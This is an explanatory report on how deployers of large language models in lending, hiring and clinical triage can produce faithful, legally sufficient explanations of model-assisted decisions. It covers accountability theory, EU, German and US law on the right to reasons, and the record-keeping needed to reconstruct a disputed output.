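# Evaluating Explanations of Large Language Model Behaviour for Accountability

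## What accountability requires of an explanation

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) describes how assistants built on such models are now used in healthcare, finance and law. Some of these uses bear on decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, an interview or an early appointment. A person who is refused may want to know why, as may a regulator or a court, and several laws now give people a right to ask. An explanation of the model's behaviour is an account of why it produced a given output. Here the explanation has to serve accountability, a relation in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another party that can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

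### From scoring models to general-purpose models

Lenders used statistical models long before language models existed, and those older models are easier to explain because their inputs are chosen in advance and their output has one meaning. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical credit-scoring model. It takes the applicant's income, employment, existing debt and credit history and returns a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the applicant will fail to repay. The lender rejects anyone whose number exceeds a threshold. Feature attribution, a method that scores each part of the input for its influence on the output, can break the number down. In the paper's example, the applicant has an income of 900, a stable job and two recent defaults. The calculation starts from a baseline of 0.4, adds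 0.2 for the income and 0.3 for the defaults, and subtracts 0.1 for the job. The result is 0.8, which is over the threshold.

A language model lacks both properties. Given a stretch of text x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, it assigns a probability, P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), to each candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers train the model on a very large body of text and then tune it with human examples and feedback. This produces billions of numerical settings that nobody chose by hand. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) notes that people do not generally understand how a model's inner workings lead to a given prediction. The input is whatever text someone supplies, such as an application form, a covering letter or the lender's instructions, and the output is more text. Responsibility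 for the word "decline" therefore cannot be divided among a short, fixed list of inputs.

The same model can also do unrelated jobs. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, introducing the *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), describes general-purpose AI as systems that can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding and translating. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) contrasts this with the late 2010s, when developers mostly built a model within one industry or for one use. It was reasonable then to centre accountability on the team that built the application. Now that team often builds on another company's model, as part of a longer chain of suppliers. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of accountability for language models, points out that suppliers revise models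 after release and their customers rewrite the instructions, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later.

### An invented example: one model, three uses

In this invented case, a provider (a company that develops and supplies a model) sells access to one general-purpose model. Three deployers (organisations that use the model in their own work) have each written their own instructions for it.

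- A lender feeds it loan applications. It returns a one-page summary ending in "approve", "refer" or "decline", and a loan officer decides.
- An employer feeds it CVs and a job description. It returns a shortlist, and a recruiter chooses whom to interview.
- A clinic feeds it referral letters from family doctors. It labels each letter "urgent" or "routine", and a nurse confirms or changes the label.

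Affected persons are the people about whom someone makes a decision with a model's help. Examples are a loan applicant with two missed card payments who is refused, a job candidate with a fourteen-month gap in her CV who gets no interview, and a patient with a persistent cough who is put in the routine queue. None of these people typed anything into the model themselves.

The three deployers use the same model, but their documents, instructions and standards for a good decision differ, as does the harm a bad decision does. Evidence that an explanation is reliable for loan forms is therefore, by itself, only weak evidence that it is reliable for referral letters.

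### The actor and the forum

Research on accountable AI relies heavily on a definition from public administration. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences as a result.

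Giving an account usually has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did, which after a failure includes explaining and justifying its conduct. The forum then questions the actor, and may doubt the information or the legitimacy of the conduct. Finally, the forum judges the conduct. In the case of the refused applicant, the lender is the actor, and the forum can be the applicant, an ombudsman or a court. The consequences might range from a reversed refusal to a fine.

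Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens requires at least the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only providing information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen have no formal power to punish but still secure redress. Transparency also falls short of accountability, because a provider can publish a hundred pages about its model without any particular forum scrutinising them. Chaturvedi and colleagues likewise criticise explainability without accountability as "description without judgement".

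*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) treats AI itself as the actor and finds that too much of today's AI fails the three stages, because people cannot question it, discuss its actions with it or sanction it. Part of this complaint is weaker for language models than for older systems, since a chatbot does answer questions, but the point about sanctions still holds because nobody can fine a model. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore count providers, deployers and professionals among the actors, and they warn of systems that seem responsive while the responsible human becomes less visible. For example, if the lender gave the refused applicant a chatbot, he could question it at length without getting an answer from anyone at the lender.

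The questioning stage requires an explanation whose claims are definite enough to dispute. The applicant may be able to show that "two missed payments in March" is false, but "a holistic review of your circumstances" gives him nothing specific to challenge. The judgement stage requires claims that are true, because otherwise the forum will judge conduct that never took place.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) treats the definition as a set of parameters to be specified for each setting, including what the actor owes the forum and under which circumstances. On that reading, being harmed by blameworthy action is almost always enough to make someone a member of the forum. In practice, affected people often have to claim that place themselves. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) examines how people demand explanations and remedies from identifiable organisations, which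 may comply, negotiate a partial change, deflect or refuse.

### Explaining an output, justifying a decision

In Bovens's account, the actor must both explain and justify. Tajouri and colleagues define an explanation as an account of what actually happened in the process that led to a decision, and a justification as reasons meant to show that the decision is acceptable. Their loan example shows how quickly an explanation can lead to a demand for justification. A lender explains a refusal by telling an applicant that her income is below the required threshold. She may then ask who set the threshold, and why at that value. More detail about the model's arithmetic will not help her, because the reply has to appeal to a norm. In another of their examples, the lender refuses because the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is above 45%, and defends the limit as a protection against over-indebtedness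 that it applies to everyone alike.

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that affected people need justifications at least as much as explanations. One of their examples is a system the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. A jobseeker might ask whether a wrong rating could harm people, or which ethical principles guided the design, and a ranking of influential inputs answers neither question. Their position paper makes a good case for offering justifications, but it relies on other people's studies and does not measure how much justifications help.

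A justification can also mislead. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) notes that someone can offer a rational-sounding basis for an unjustifiable decision to discourage the recipient from contesting it. Tajouri and colleagues tie a justification's success to the recipient's reasoned acceptance, but a recipient may also accept a fluent falsehood. Suppose the lender defends its refusal by citing its policy on missed payments, but the model's output was "decline" because of the applicant's postcode, and the loan officer simply followed it. Even if the policy is sound, it does not justify a refusal based on postcode.

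Administrative law has long dealt with this problem among human officials. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes what decision records should contain. It draws on administrative law for the principle that the reasons that count are those the authority relied on when it took the decision. American courts regard reasons given later with suspicion, as rationalisation after the fact. Whether the reasons are adequate is also separate from whether the decision is correct. A lender can explain a mistaken refusal fully and honestly, or make a correct one and leave no reasons. These rules were developed for public bodies, but the point about timing is relevant to language models too. If the loan officer asks the model in June why it produced "decline" in May, the reply is new text, written after the decision.

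The explanation must also cover what the officer did. Tajouri and colleagues stress that most such systems produce recommendations and a person decides. Explaining why the model produced the word "decline" does not show whether the officer read the file or accepted the recommendation without reading it.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what actually produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish the two after finding that many conflated them. An explanation is useful if it helps a particular reader do what they need to do. An explanation can have any one of these qualities without the others.

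An explanation can be faithful without being convincing or useful. If the clinic's nurse received a complete numerical trace of the computation behind the label "routine", the explanation would be as accurate as possible, but it could not convince her or help her decide whether to move the patient up the queue. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a faithful explanation may be too technical to support any concrete decision.

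Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be an interpretation that is convincing but false. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction about reoffending alongside such an interpretation and takes it for the model's reasoning. The judge then bases a legal decision on considerations that played no part in the prediction.

An explanation can be useful even when it is untrue and unconvincing. The same authors invented a system that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to the model, though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answer. They fall on random content words when the answer is right and on random punctuation marks when it is wrong. A user who sees highlighted punctuation will distrust the wrong answer and avoid a mistake.

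That last case seems to conflict with the view of Herrewijnen and colleagues that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The conflict mostly disappears when we specify the task. The highlights help a user decide whether to accept an answer, but a loan applicant would not improve his chances by changing the punctuation on his form.

Plausibility, too, depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that technical vocabulary may persuade a patient where a doctor would spot the faulty reasoning. They also cite studies in which people found a model's explanation of its own wrong answer persuasive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a fluent, coherent explanation can miss the computations that influenced the output. A reader's approval is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg rule it out altogether,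 arguing that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. As one alternative, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes checking whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, since any explanation simplifies. Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging faithfulness by degree, so that one can call a method faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs. The lender needs a method that is faithful enough for loan applications like the one in dispute.

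### Who is asking

Public bodies answer to several forums at once, and these want different information and apply different criteria, which Bovens called the problem of many eyes. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) sorts the audiences for AI explanations into developers, owners, regulators, domain experts, and end users together with society at large. The last group puts bank customers and patients alongside lay users. For decisions about people, it is better to separate those who use the model from those the decision affects, as Ziems and colleagues do, because a loan officer can ask the model another question and the applicant usually cannot.

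| Audience | In the invented example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | The refused applicant, the rejected candidate, the patient in the routine queue | Why did this happen to me, was it right, and what can I do about it? |
| Professional user | The loan officer, the recruiter, the nurse | Should I accept this output in this case? |
| Auditor | A reviewer of a year's loan decisions | Did the decisions follow the stated policy, and do the records prove it? |
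| Regulator | A financial supervisor, an equality body, a health inspectorate | Does this use of the model comply with the law? |
| Developer | The provider's engineers, the deployer's staff who write the instructions | What produced this output, and how do we correct it? |

A single explanation will rarely serve all five. Tajouri and colleagues wrote sample explanations of a loan refusal for different readers. The applicant learns that another 100 euros of monthly income would secure the loan. The auditor reads about a regulatory threshold and the size of the requested credit relative to existing debt. The developer sees how much each input contributed, with recent defaults weighing most, and a warning about errors for applicants under 30. The applicant's and developer's explanations can both be true, because the easiest thing to change need not be the main cause. But an applicant who mistook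 the advice about income for the reason would misunderstand the refusal.

### The order of the work

A deployer dealing with the refused applicant first establishes to whom it owes an explanation and what the explanation must contain. It then decides exactly what it is explaining and secures the records, since the model or the instructions may soon change. Much of earlier explainable AI was designed for models like the credit scorer, so the deployer checks which of a method's assumptions still hold before using it. It then chooses a kind of explanation, such as the model's own account, a link to source documents or an analysis of the model's internals.

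The deployer next tests whether the explanation is faithful. It checks whether the stated reasons predict the model's behaviour and, where the model writes out reasoning before its answer, whether that reasoning shows what drove the answer. Trials with readers come after these tests, because trials alone could give a good score to an unfaithful explanation. The deployer also has to find out whether the applicant can use the explanation to challenge the refusal. Only then can it decide whether the evidence is enough, and the employer and the clinic must each make that decision for themselves.

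## Finding out who is owed an explanation and what it must contain

The refused loan applicant may have a legal right to an explanation, but what it must contain depends on where he lives, what kind of credit he wanted and how much the loan officer contributed to the decision. A deployer can turn any of the relevant laws into a working specification by identifying what triggers the duty, who must explain, what the explanation must contain and what the recipient should be able to do with it. European courts have set out these requirements in the most detail, but their leading cases concern credit scores, so applying them to a language model takes some inference.

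The central text is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may take such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person reach a human, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which in the invented example is the lender, the employer or the clinic. The controller normally has one month to answer a request.

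### A refused ten-euro phone contract

Lawyers long disputed whether "meaningful information" amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but it replied that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK anything more.

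It had sent CK a score showing very good credit standing, and said that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. Yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford ten euros a month.

A Vienna court had to decide what explanation the company still owed CK, and it appointed an expert. The expert said CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. She should also get a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

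The Court of Justice took a different approach, holding that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. It reasoned that people have a right to contest automated decisions and cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for them, so the information they receive must be good enough for that use. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether explanations do help people contest decisions.

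"Actually applied" is, in legal terms, a requirement that the explanation be faithful. A general account of credit scoring would not meet it, nor would a description of a sound policy that the company could have applied but did not. The Court also held that if the Vienna court confirmed that the result the company had sent CK differed from the one behind the refusal, the company must explain why.

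The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. The Court concluded that a company cannot meet the duty by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail. A lender using a language model would therefore not meet it by sending the applicant the model's numerical settings or a complete trace of its computation. The lender also cannot plead that language models are too complicated to explain, because the Court held that complexity does not relieve the controller of the duty. That holding is awkward for deployers of language models, who must explain a process that their own engineers may not understand.

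The English text of the judgment requires that the person be able to understand which of her data the company used. The press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The longer version is the safer guide, since listing the data without explaining how they were used would hardly describe a procedure.

The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently clear to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This explanation uses a counterfactual, a changed version of an input used to see whether the output changes too. Counterfactuals are easy to produce for a conventional credit scorer, because someone can change the income figure and run the calculation again. A lender can also rerun a language model on an altered application, but a single rerun is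 weaker evidence there because the answer may vary between runs or shift with the wording. The Court said the method might suffice for profiling of this kind, but did not prescribe it for every case.

### Who weighs trade secrets

The Court held that a controller which believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and may order full or partial disclosure. Dun & Bradstreet therefore could not decide for itself that secrecy outweighed CK's rights. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would endanger a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

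The ruling leaves CK with limited means of checking the explanation herself. She can inspect her own data for errors and obtain the company's credit profile of her, but she has no automatic right to the list of other people's scores that the expert thought necessary for verification. In practice, an authority or a court is better able to check whether the stated procedure was actually used, so the deployer also needs evidence that its explanation is accurate.

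A lender using a language model may also find that the model's provider holds much of that evidence. The GDPR lets a supervisory authority demand information from both the controller and any processor (a company that handles data on the controller's behalf). The lender should still secure access to the evidence by contract, because it must answer the applicant regardless.

### When a score or recommendation counts as the decision

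In CK's case, one company calculated the score and another refused the contract. The Court of Justice had dealt with this arrangement in December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), which concerned Germany's best-known credit bureau. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. Otherwise, the bureau could say that it had decided nothing and the bank could say that it did not know how the score arose, leaving the person without an explanation from either. Hubrig's (2026) critical commentary, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, describes German consumers being sent back and forth between bureau and bank for decades.

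The 2023 ruling left open how a refused customer could show that the score had been decisive when she cannot see how the bank made its decision. Germany's Federal Court of Justice answered this question on 21 October 2026 in four parallel cases against SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them. The claimant had received a letter with a table of scores that gave him probabilities of meeting his obligations ranging from 2.13% to 22.43% for inquiries from the same bank, but the letter did not explain the difference.

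The German court applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA's calculation met the first two. The last requires a third party to have relied decisively on the score, but the court eased the burden of proving this. Under what Hubrig calls the lightning-and-thunder rule, the claimant need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an adverse contractual decision soon followed. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA shows otherwise.

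Where the three conditions hold, SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind its rating of each type of data, how it weighs the types against one another, and anything obviously puzzling, such as widely differing scores. Listing the types with ratings from "++" to "–" is not enough. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court also rejected the general claim that explaining the weighting would reveal a protected algorithm.

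The court still set aside the judgments against SCHUFA and sent the cases back to Dresden. The lower court had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed anyone. Pfitzer notes that the GDPR also gives no right to an account of a score's "Aussagekraft" (informative value) or of how scientifically robust the scoring model is. An applicant can thus learn how the bureau reached his score without learning whether such scores predict anything well.

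Hubrig objects that the court has reduced a right of democratic control to a tool for limiting damage after the event. The criticism is reasonable on policy grounds, since nobody can use this right to inspect a system before it refuses them. But the wording of Article 15(1)(h) partly supports the court. It ties the information to automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22, though it requires the information "at least in those cases" and so does not forbid deployers from offering more.

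None of these claimants faced a language model, and the three invented deployers each present a different problem under the same test.

- The lender's officer takes the final decision, which points away from Article 22. But if she approves whatever the model recommends, her signature may not help. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.
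- The employer's recruiter chooses whom to interview, but only from the model's shortlist. If nobody looks at the remaining CVs, the candidate with the fourteen-month gap has received a fully automated rejection, even though a human made every choice further down the line.
- The clinic uses health data, to which a stricter rule applies. Article 22(4) forbids fully automated decisions based on such data unless the person explicitly consents or a law permits it for a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards. If the nurse merely confirms labels, the clinic may have to justify using the system at all before it gets to explaining an output.

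### Two newer European duties

The GDPR's condition that a decision be solely automated leaves out many cases in which a person really decides with a model's help. Two later laws cover some of these cases.

The Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Under Article 18(8), a consumer may request human intervention whenever the assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. "Involves" is much broader than "solely", and it plainly covers a lender whose model writes a summary for a loan officer. The lender must give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer may then express a view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

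The directive takes effect through national laws. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a committee report on the German bill, gives 20 November 2025 as the deadline for adopting them. The directive required them to apply from 20 November 2026. Germany's new rule on credit scoring, section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, took effect that day. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, had objected to a draft rule's absolute ban on using address data. A lender under such a ban would need to know whether its model used the postcode, whatever reason the applicant was given.

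The third right is in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, even if the system did not make the decision alone. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person may then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

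Annex III lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that filter job applications, so it probably covers the lender and the employer. It is less clear whether it covers the clinic, because the annex lists systems that triage emergency patients, and sorting family doctors' referral letters is arguably a different task. The clinic's tool may still be high-risk as a medical device, but Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III.

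| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | An adverse decision based on output from a high-risk system in Annex III |
| Who must explain | The controller, which can include a credit bureau | The creditor | The deployer |
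| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Next step for the person | Reach a human, express a view, contest the decision | Express a view, obtain a review | None in the article itself; other laws supply the remedy |

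### What the AI Act's delay means for Article 86

EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces its text. The rules for Annex III systems would have started six days later, but will now start on 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

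The postponement of the obligations for high-risk systems does not necessarily extend to Article 86. Those obligations are in Chapter III of the Act, along with Article 6, which sets the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the postponement covered the first three sections of Chapter III but not Article 86.

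On that drafting, Article 86 formally applies already but depends on a classification that does not yet apply. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could reply that Annex III expressly lists creditworthiness assessment and that Article 86 requires nothing more. The lender's argument looks somewhat stronger, because Article 6 exempts some listed systems from the high-risk category, so being listed does not settle a system's status. The answer depends on the amended Article 113, which sets the Act's dates, and a deployer should check its wording before refusing a request on the ground that the right does not yet apply.

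The delay makes less difference to the lender than to the employer, because Article 86(3) limits the right to an explanation to cases where EU law does not already provide it. The Consumer Credit Directive already entitles most loan applicants to an explanation, and the GDPR does so for anyone subject to a solely automated decision. Neither law covers a job candidate whose CV a recruiter read and rejected after seeing the model's ranking. Article 86 would give her a right to an explanation that those laws do not, and the delay postpones it. The 2026 regulation also restates that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, so deployers' GDPR duties still apply during the delay.

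Article 25 of the AI Act, as amended, affects whether a deployer will be able to explain its system's behaviour. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one can become the legal provider of the new system. The original provider must then supply documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers are not to turn its system into a high-risk one. A lender should therefore read the provider's terms before building anything, because terms that exclude credit decisions may also leave the lender without the information it needs for an explanation.

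### Reasons for refusal in American credit law

Under American credit law, refusing an applicant triggers a duty to explain, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally require a creditor to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the creditor refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. It may not simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

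According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be the ones the creditor actually considered or scored, and the creditor must disclose a principal reason even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. But the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can cite "length of residence", for example, without adding that the residence was too short. An American notice can therefore be faithful and still tell the applicant less about the logic than *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires. Its advantage is that the applicant can receive it without proving that the decision was automated.

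A language model does not give the creditor a fixed list of factors to pick from when stating the principal reasons for a refusal. If the real cause was the applicant's postcode, a notice citing missed payments would be unlawful, although specific and plausible.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued two circulars that address complex models. In 2022 it took the position that a creditor may not use a model so opaque that the creditor cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it warned creditors not to tick the nearest item on a sample form if that item did not reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025, so a lender should check that both circulars are still in effect before citing them. Even if they were withdrawn, the duty to give reasons would remain, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B.

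### California's rules and the clinician's review

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making come closer to the European model. They cover significant decisions, including those about lending, employment and healthcare, in which technology fully or substantially replaces human judgement. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the affected person may ask for the system's purpose, the outcome, and enough information about the logic to understand how the system processed their data. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

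The rules will probably affect the employer more than the lender or the clinic, because California's privacy act exempts much of the data that federal financial-privacy law and medical-privacy laws already cover, including a good deal of what lenders and clinics hold. The regulations also let a business leave trade secrets out of its answer without submitting them to an authority to weigh, as it would have to in Europe.

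US federal law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let a health professional, such as the nurse in the clinic, independently review the basis of each recommendation so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. In guidance reissued in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends providing a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of validation. It also recommends showing relevant information about the individual patient and identifying any that is missing.

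This condition gives the patient no right to an explanation. If a product fails it, the FDA may regulate that product as a device. The condition is still hard for a language model to meet. The label "routine" alone gives the nurse no basis to review, and if she rereads the letter, she is doing the triage again. If the model adds that the patient has no warning signs, she can check that statement against the letter. But unless the statement is faithful, she is not reviewing the actual basis of the recommendation.

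### Ordinary chatbot advice

All these rights require a decision about someone, or at least an assessment that feeds into one. Suppose a man asks the lender's public chatbot whether people with two missed payments usually get loans, and it replies that they often do not. He may decide not to apply. But nobody has made a decision about him, so he has no right under Article 22 or Article 86 to an explanation of the reply. The same is true of a patient who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a cough and stays at home on its advice. If the company holds personal data from the conversation, the GDPR lets the user obtain a copy, but the copy does not show why the model answered as it did.

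In Europe, the user does get disclosure. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that from August 2026 banks must disclose their use of chatbots to customers, despite the wider delay. This rule, Article 50 of the AI Act, does not require banks to give reasons for what the chatbot writes.

However, under the commentary on Regulation B, a creditor has treated an inquiry as an application if it evaluates the consumer's information, decides to decline and tells the consumer so. If the chatbot asks for the man's income and debts and then tells him that the lender would refuse him, the lender may owe him a notice with specific reasons. Deployers should check what their chatbots actually do, since a disclaimer that the chat is "for information only" may not stop it from counting as an application.

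### From legal duties to a specification

A European lender can combine these duties into requirements that its explanation either meets or fails. The explanation should:

- identify the applicant's data that the system used;
- state what counted against him, and how;
- describe what the model and the officer actually did in his case;
- report a change that would have altered the result, if the lender has tested one;
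- be short and plain enough for him to follow;
- tell him how to correct the data, give his view and obtain a review.

"Your application did not meet our criteria after a holistic review" fails nearly all of them. A better letter would say that a language model read his application form and six months of card statements, that it recommended refusal mainly because of two missed payments in March, and that an officer checked the statements and agreed. It might add that the model recommended approval when the lender reran the application without the missed payments. Any of these claims could be false, so the lender needs evidence for each before sending the letter.

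| Use | Who asks | What the deployer owes | What the explanation must enable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | The refused applicant; an authority or court if he complains | EU: an explanation under the Consumer Credit Directive, and under the GDPR if the model in effect decided. US: specific principal reasons, even if a human decided | Correcting wrong data, answering the stated reasons, obtaining a review |
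| Employer | The rejected candidate; an equality body or court | EU: a GDPR explanation if nobody looked beyond the shortlist; otherwise Article 86, subject to its start date. California: the logic and outcome, if no human was really involved | Contesting the exclusion, and seeing whether a factor such as a career gap drove it |
| Clinic | The nurse, before she confirms the label; the patient in the routine queue | EU: a GDPR explanation if the nurse only confirms labels, where such use is lawful at all; Article 86 only if the tool counts as emergency triage. US: a basis the nurse can review, if the software is to stay outside device regulation | For the nurse, overruling the label; for the patient, asking a human to reconsider the priority |

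## Fixing what is being explained and keeping the records

The lender's letter told the refused applicant that a language model had recommended refusal, but the same model might have recommended approval under different instructions. One version of the model received the lender's instructions, the applicant's documents and perhaps an extract from the lender's credit policy. Software picked each token of the output using settings that the lender or the provider had chosen, and a loan officer acted on the result. The lender has to explain what all of these parts did together on the day of the decision.

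A change to any part of the system can change the outcome. If a lender added "treat missed payments as a serious warning" to the model's instructions in April, that sentence may explain a loan refusal in May better than anything about the model itself.

*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026), an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, points out that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the retrieved documents or the thresholds that shaped a particular result. Because providers keep updating the models they host, a company without version records may be unable to tell which configuration produced a disputed decision.

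Researchers who study the reliability of models can make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) requested one model under the name "latest" and did not log which version answered in the main runs. A separate test on the same day recorded the version, and all 2,250 requests had gone to the same one. A lender trying to establish in September which version it used in May is unlikely to have such a test.

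### The records behind one refusal

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a chronological log of technical events and human decisions, such as who approved a new version and on what conditions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need after something goes wrong, including the settings required to run the system again. The table adapts the log and the list to the lender.

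| Record | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The provider assigns it; the deployer must log it for each request |
| Model documentation, test results and change log | Provider |
| Provider's own instructions and safety filters | Provider |
| Deployer's instructions, with dates of changes | Deployer |
| Documents and retrieved text, exactly as the model received them | Deployer |
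| Sampling settings and random seed | Deployer for those it can set, provider for the rest |
| Calls to other software, and the results | Deployer, or the company that runs the software |
| Complete output | Deployer |
| Written reasoning, if any | Provider, unless it passes the full text on |
| Rules or thresholds applied to the output | Deployer |
| What the officer saw, changed and decided, and when | Deployer |
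| Who approved this configuration, and for what use | Deployer |

A lender that runs a downloadable model on its own machines holds nearly all of this itself, apart from the records of how the developer trained and tested the model.

The provider's copy may not last long. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. If an applicant complains in the third month, the lender's records may be the only ones left. The lender should therefore save its own copy at the time of the decision and keep it for as long as the applicant can bring a challenge. Holding sensitive financial data for longer increases the privacy risk. Ojewale and colleagues suggest limiting that risk by keeping only redacted summaries in the main log, with references to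 full documents that fewer people can open.

Their log also makes later tampering detectable. The software computes a hash for each entry from its text and the previous entry's hash. A hash is a short string that changes if its input changes, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain, so the authors suggest adding digital signatures or recording hashes with an outside timestamping service. Neither measure would catch an entry that was false from the start, such as an officer's note that she had reviewed a file she never opened.

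### Who answers when responsibility is shared

Percy and d'Avila Garcez argue that each company in the supply chain should be accountable for its own contribution, backed by documentation, contracts and independent checks. All of them would monitor the system after release, because testing beforehand misses many harms. Users would also be accountable for their conduct, since their prompts help shape the output.

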